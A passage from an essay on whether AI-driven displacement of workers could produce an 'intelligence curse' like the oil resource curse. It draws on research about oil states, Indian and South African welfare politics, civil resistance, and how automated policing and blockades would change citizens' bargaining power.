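5. Governments then have a reason to spend the money on AI instead, especially if they are competing with other countries.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI doesn't run out as oil does, and because oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials.

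The argument is weakest where it infers behaviour from incentives. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working and will never again add much to tax revenue. But pensioners vote, and many have savings and working children, so they are better placed than a future population in which hardly anyone has a job. Oil states are a closer comparison to that future.

### What happened in oil states

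Oil seems to help dictatorships survive. Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Countries with oil may differ from those without it in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil or minerals, and some results even pointed to a benefit.

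Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but a pronounced one after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

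Their explanation is that foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and so gained an income that did not depend on taxing their people. The debate is about Ross's own work, so Ross is not a neutral judge of it. But the timing fits the explanation. A study of the debate also has to compare oil states with countries without oil, which Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country histories did not do.

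If this explanation is right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. A government that taxes them heavily could ignore its citizens because it wouldn't depend on their taxes. A government whose citizens lose their jobs to foreign AI companies that it can't tax would still need its citizens' taxes, but they would have little income to tax.

The evidence on countries that were already democratic is much less clear. Ross describes some studies in which oil made democracies more stable, others in which it made no difference, and a few in which the effect depended on the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions. The research therefore gives more reason to worry about displaced people in dictatorships than in established democracies.

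Norway is the usual example of a democracy that avoided the resource curse. It had stable elections and a capable civil service before it found oil, and the government saves its oil revenue in a fund. At the end of 2025, the fund was worth about 21,300 billion kroner, or 3.8 million per resident, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues* (2026). Over time, the government may spend only the fund's expected real return, currently estimated at 3% a year, or 114,000 kroner per resident.

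But Norway never stopped relying on its residents. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* puts taxes other than those on petroleum at just over 40% of the mainland economy in 2025. That would be roughly 1,800 billion kroner, about three times the 579 billion the government expects to take from the fund in 2026, according to *The Revised National Budget*. Norwegians also run the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. Norway's example supports building strong institutions early, but it can't show how a democracy would treat citizens whose work and taxes it did not need.

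Oil states also differ greatly in how well they look after people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, there were still 109 infant deaths per thousand births in 2010.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) argues that Oman's rulers became generous because they were afraid. In the 1960s and 1970s they faced an organised rebellion that aimed to overthrow them. Oil money allowed them to fight it and to pay for clinics and schools that reduced its support. Across many countries, oil states that faced such movements had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than other oil states over the following 15 years. Separatist movements had no such effect, and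 Eibl and Hertog do not expect brief protests to have one either.

Omanis gained welfare but not much say in government. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil money prefer welfare to elections because welfare lets them keep control of policy. Their theory also depends on repression being risky, since soldiers may change sides. A ruler with police machines that could not change sides would have less reason to provide welfare such as clinics.

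### Voters whose labour nobody needs

Votes are the one source of leverage that automation does not directly weaken, because an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as anyone else's. India has hundreds of millions of poor voters whom large companies do not need as workers. Chatterjee (2008) argues in *Democracy and Economic Transformation in India* that modern industry uses too few workers to employ the farmers whose land it takes. Governments nevertheless help these farmers find another way to make a living.

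Chatterjee builds on the economist Kalyan Sanyal, who distinguished companies that produce to expand their capital from a "need economy", in which people produce to support themselves. Sanyal argued that growth keeps depriving people of land and tools, and that governments keep giving some of them a new livelihood. In India this support has included easy loans, subsidised grain, free school meals and, when Chatterjee was writing, up to 100 days of guaranteed work a year. A household that got all 100 days still had to support itself for the rest of the year.

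*The Politics of the Governed* (Chatterjee 2004) describes groups that press the state to negotiate over what they will get, often by breaking the law. Chatterjee calls this way of dealing with officials "political society". One example is unlicensed vendors who give a mayor their votes in return for being left alone. Indian governments negotiate with such groups partly because the poor can vote, and partly out of fear that people with nothing to live on will become what Chatterjee calls "dangerous classes". India's peasants are a counterexample to the claim that governments heed only those who fund them, because the state no longer raises much money from taxes on farmland or crops.

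People in informal economies today have more leverage than fully displaced people would. They buy goods in the ordinary market, and their relatives include soldiers, police and factory workers. Some own land that companies want. In 2007, villagers in Nandigram, West Bengal, dug up roads to keep officials away from land that the state wanted for a chemical complex. Police killed 14 people, the government dropped the plan, and the ruling parties lost the next state election after 34 years in power. The villagers could vote, disrupt the project and hold on to land that the investors needed.

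Sanyal's theory also needs better evidence. In *Exclusion, Surplus Population, and the Labour Question in Postcolonial Capitalism*, Bhattacharya, Kesar and Mehra propose a research programme to revise the theory and test it empirically. One difficulty is separating the effect of votes from that of charity, foreign pressure or fear of unrest, since any of these can lead a government to hand out grain.

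The anthropologist Tania Li is less confident that governments will step in. In *To Make Live or Let Die?* (2010), she asks who would act to keep people alive when companies want their land but not their labour. She contrasts India, where campaigners established a "right to food", with Indonesia, where the massacre of the organised left in 1965 and 1966 meant the dispossessed had few defenders. The countries differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits Eibl and Hertog's finding that organisation matters.

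South Africa gives cash to many people whose labour the economy does not use. In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), the anthropologist James Ferguson describes how grants came to reach about 30% of the population in a country where a quarter of the workforce had no job. Ferguson thinks people could claim such payments as a "rightful share" of the country's wealth because they are among its owners, without having to show that they had worked or were unable to. That argument would suit an economy in which AI did most of the work.

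South Africa's grants went mainly to children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Unemployed adults had been able to vote since 1994 but got no grant of their own until the 2020 pandemic. It paid 350 rand a month, less than the official cost of enough food. Voting brought real help to the poor, but that help took a long time to reach the group that most resembles people displaced by AI.

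Votes may also have less effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Voters could still remove a minister, but the next one might consult the same systems and reach the same decisions. And if a government loses an election and refuses to leave, it usually has to go because officials and soldiers stop obeying it.

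### Soldiers and police who refuse

The best-known evidence on such refusals is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They found that nonviolent campaigns usually attract more people from more parts of society, which makes soldiers, police and officials more likely to change sides. Officers may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives.

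Chenoweth later pointed out that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, although Bahrain's 2011 uprising was an exception. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people. Mass displacement could easily leave that many people with a grievance and free time. But the figure describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that a future one would succeed. People are more willing to join a protest, and soldiers to abandon a government, when the government already looks weak.

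Protest has also become less successful. According to a 2020 article by Chenoweth, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Average peak participation had fallen to 1.3% of the population, from 2.7% in the 1990s. Chenoweth blames the lower success rate partly on movements relying on marches and neglecting general strikes, which put more pressure on a government. Displaced people could not hold a general strike, because they would have no work to stop.

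This decline began before governments could automate much policing, so it can't be evidence of what automated police would do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government currently has to avoid antagonising its own forces or doing too much harm to the people they come from, and that individual officers can refuse an order. AI could weaken both limits through autonomous weapons and much wider surveillance. It might also help a government predict unrest and stop it before it starts. Restrepo's model is consistent with this, since policing is one example of the bottleneck work that the economy eventually automates.

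Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and they give no case in which machines alone have put down an uprising. But a government could become much harder to resist without replacing all its police. Suppose it needs 8,000 of its 10,000 police to clear the centre of the capital. If a quarter of the force refuses, it fails. If drones and cameras reduce the number needed to 200, it can choose the most loyal 2% of the force and pay them very well. Each of the 200 has more power than an ordinary officer had, but the protesters are much less likely to be related to any of them.

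If policing were fully automated, no human officers would be left to refuse an order to attack peaceful protesters. An AI system might refuse if its developers had trained it to. That would make people safer, but their safety would depend on whoever controlled the training, and they would have nothing to withhold as leverage to keep it.

### Blockades in partly and fully automated economies

Governments and companies are unlikely to automate everything at once, and in a partly automated economy a small group may be able to cause more disruption than before. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and its technicians arrive by road. If one site does the work of 50,000 office staff, stopping its deliveries for a week could cost more than a strike at any one of the offices it replaced. El Alto's residents and Argentina's piqueteros got governments to negotiate by blocking ordinary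 roads, even without such a concentrated target.

Owners can guard against blockades by building away from cities, keeping larger stocks and arranging several routes to each site. Drago and Laine observe that governments in many resource-rich states build only what they need to extract oil and move it to a port. Those roads and pipelines are vulnerable, but few people live near enough to block them. Displaced people who formed a separate economy on cheap land might be just as far from anything the owners needed.

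In a fully automated economy, machines could also repair damage, redirect traffic and clear the road. In the earlier blockade example, the owners lost 20 and the workers lost 5, and the threat was worth 7.5 to the workers. If machines reduced the owners' loss to 5, the threat would be worth nothing. A general shutdown would also do less damage. The PCC's attacks brought São Paulo to a halt because frightened people stayed at home, but a city whose workers were machines would keep running.

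The order in which jobs are automated could therefore matter a lot. If machines take office and factory jobs first, displaced people will face police officers who come from the same neighbourhoods and may fear for their own jobs. If policing is automated first, most people will still be able to strike. A government could use drones to break up their pickets, but forcing a nurse or an engineer to do good work would be much harder.

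Gains that people win in such a period might outlast their bargaining power. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing the returns. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to persist once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to unite against. Argentina's government got around this by freezing a benefit and letting inflation reduce its value. A payment set as a percentage of compute income would be harder to erode that way, though a government that no longer feared its citizens could still repeal it.
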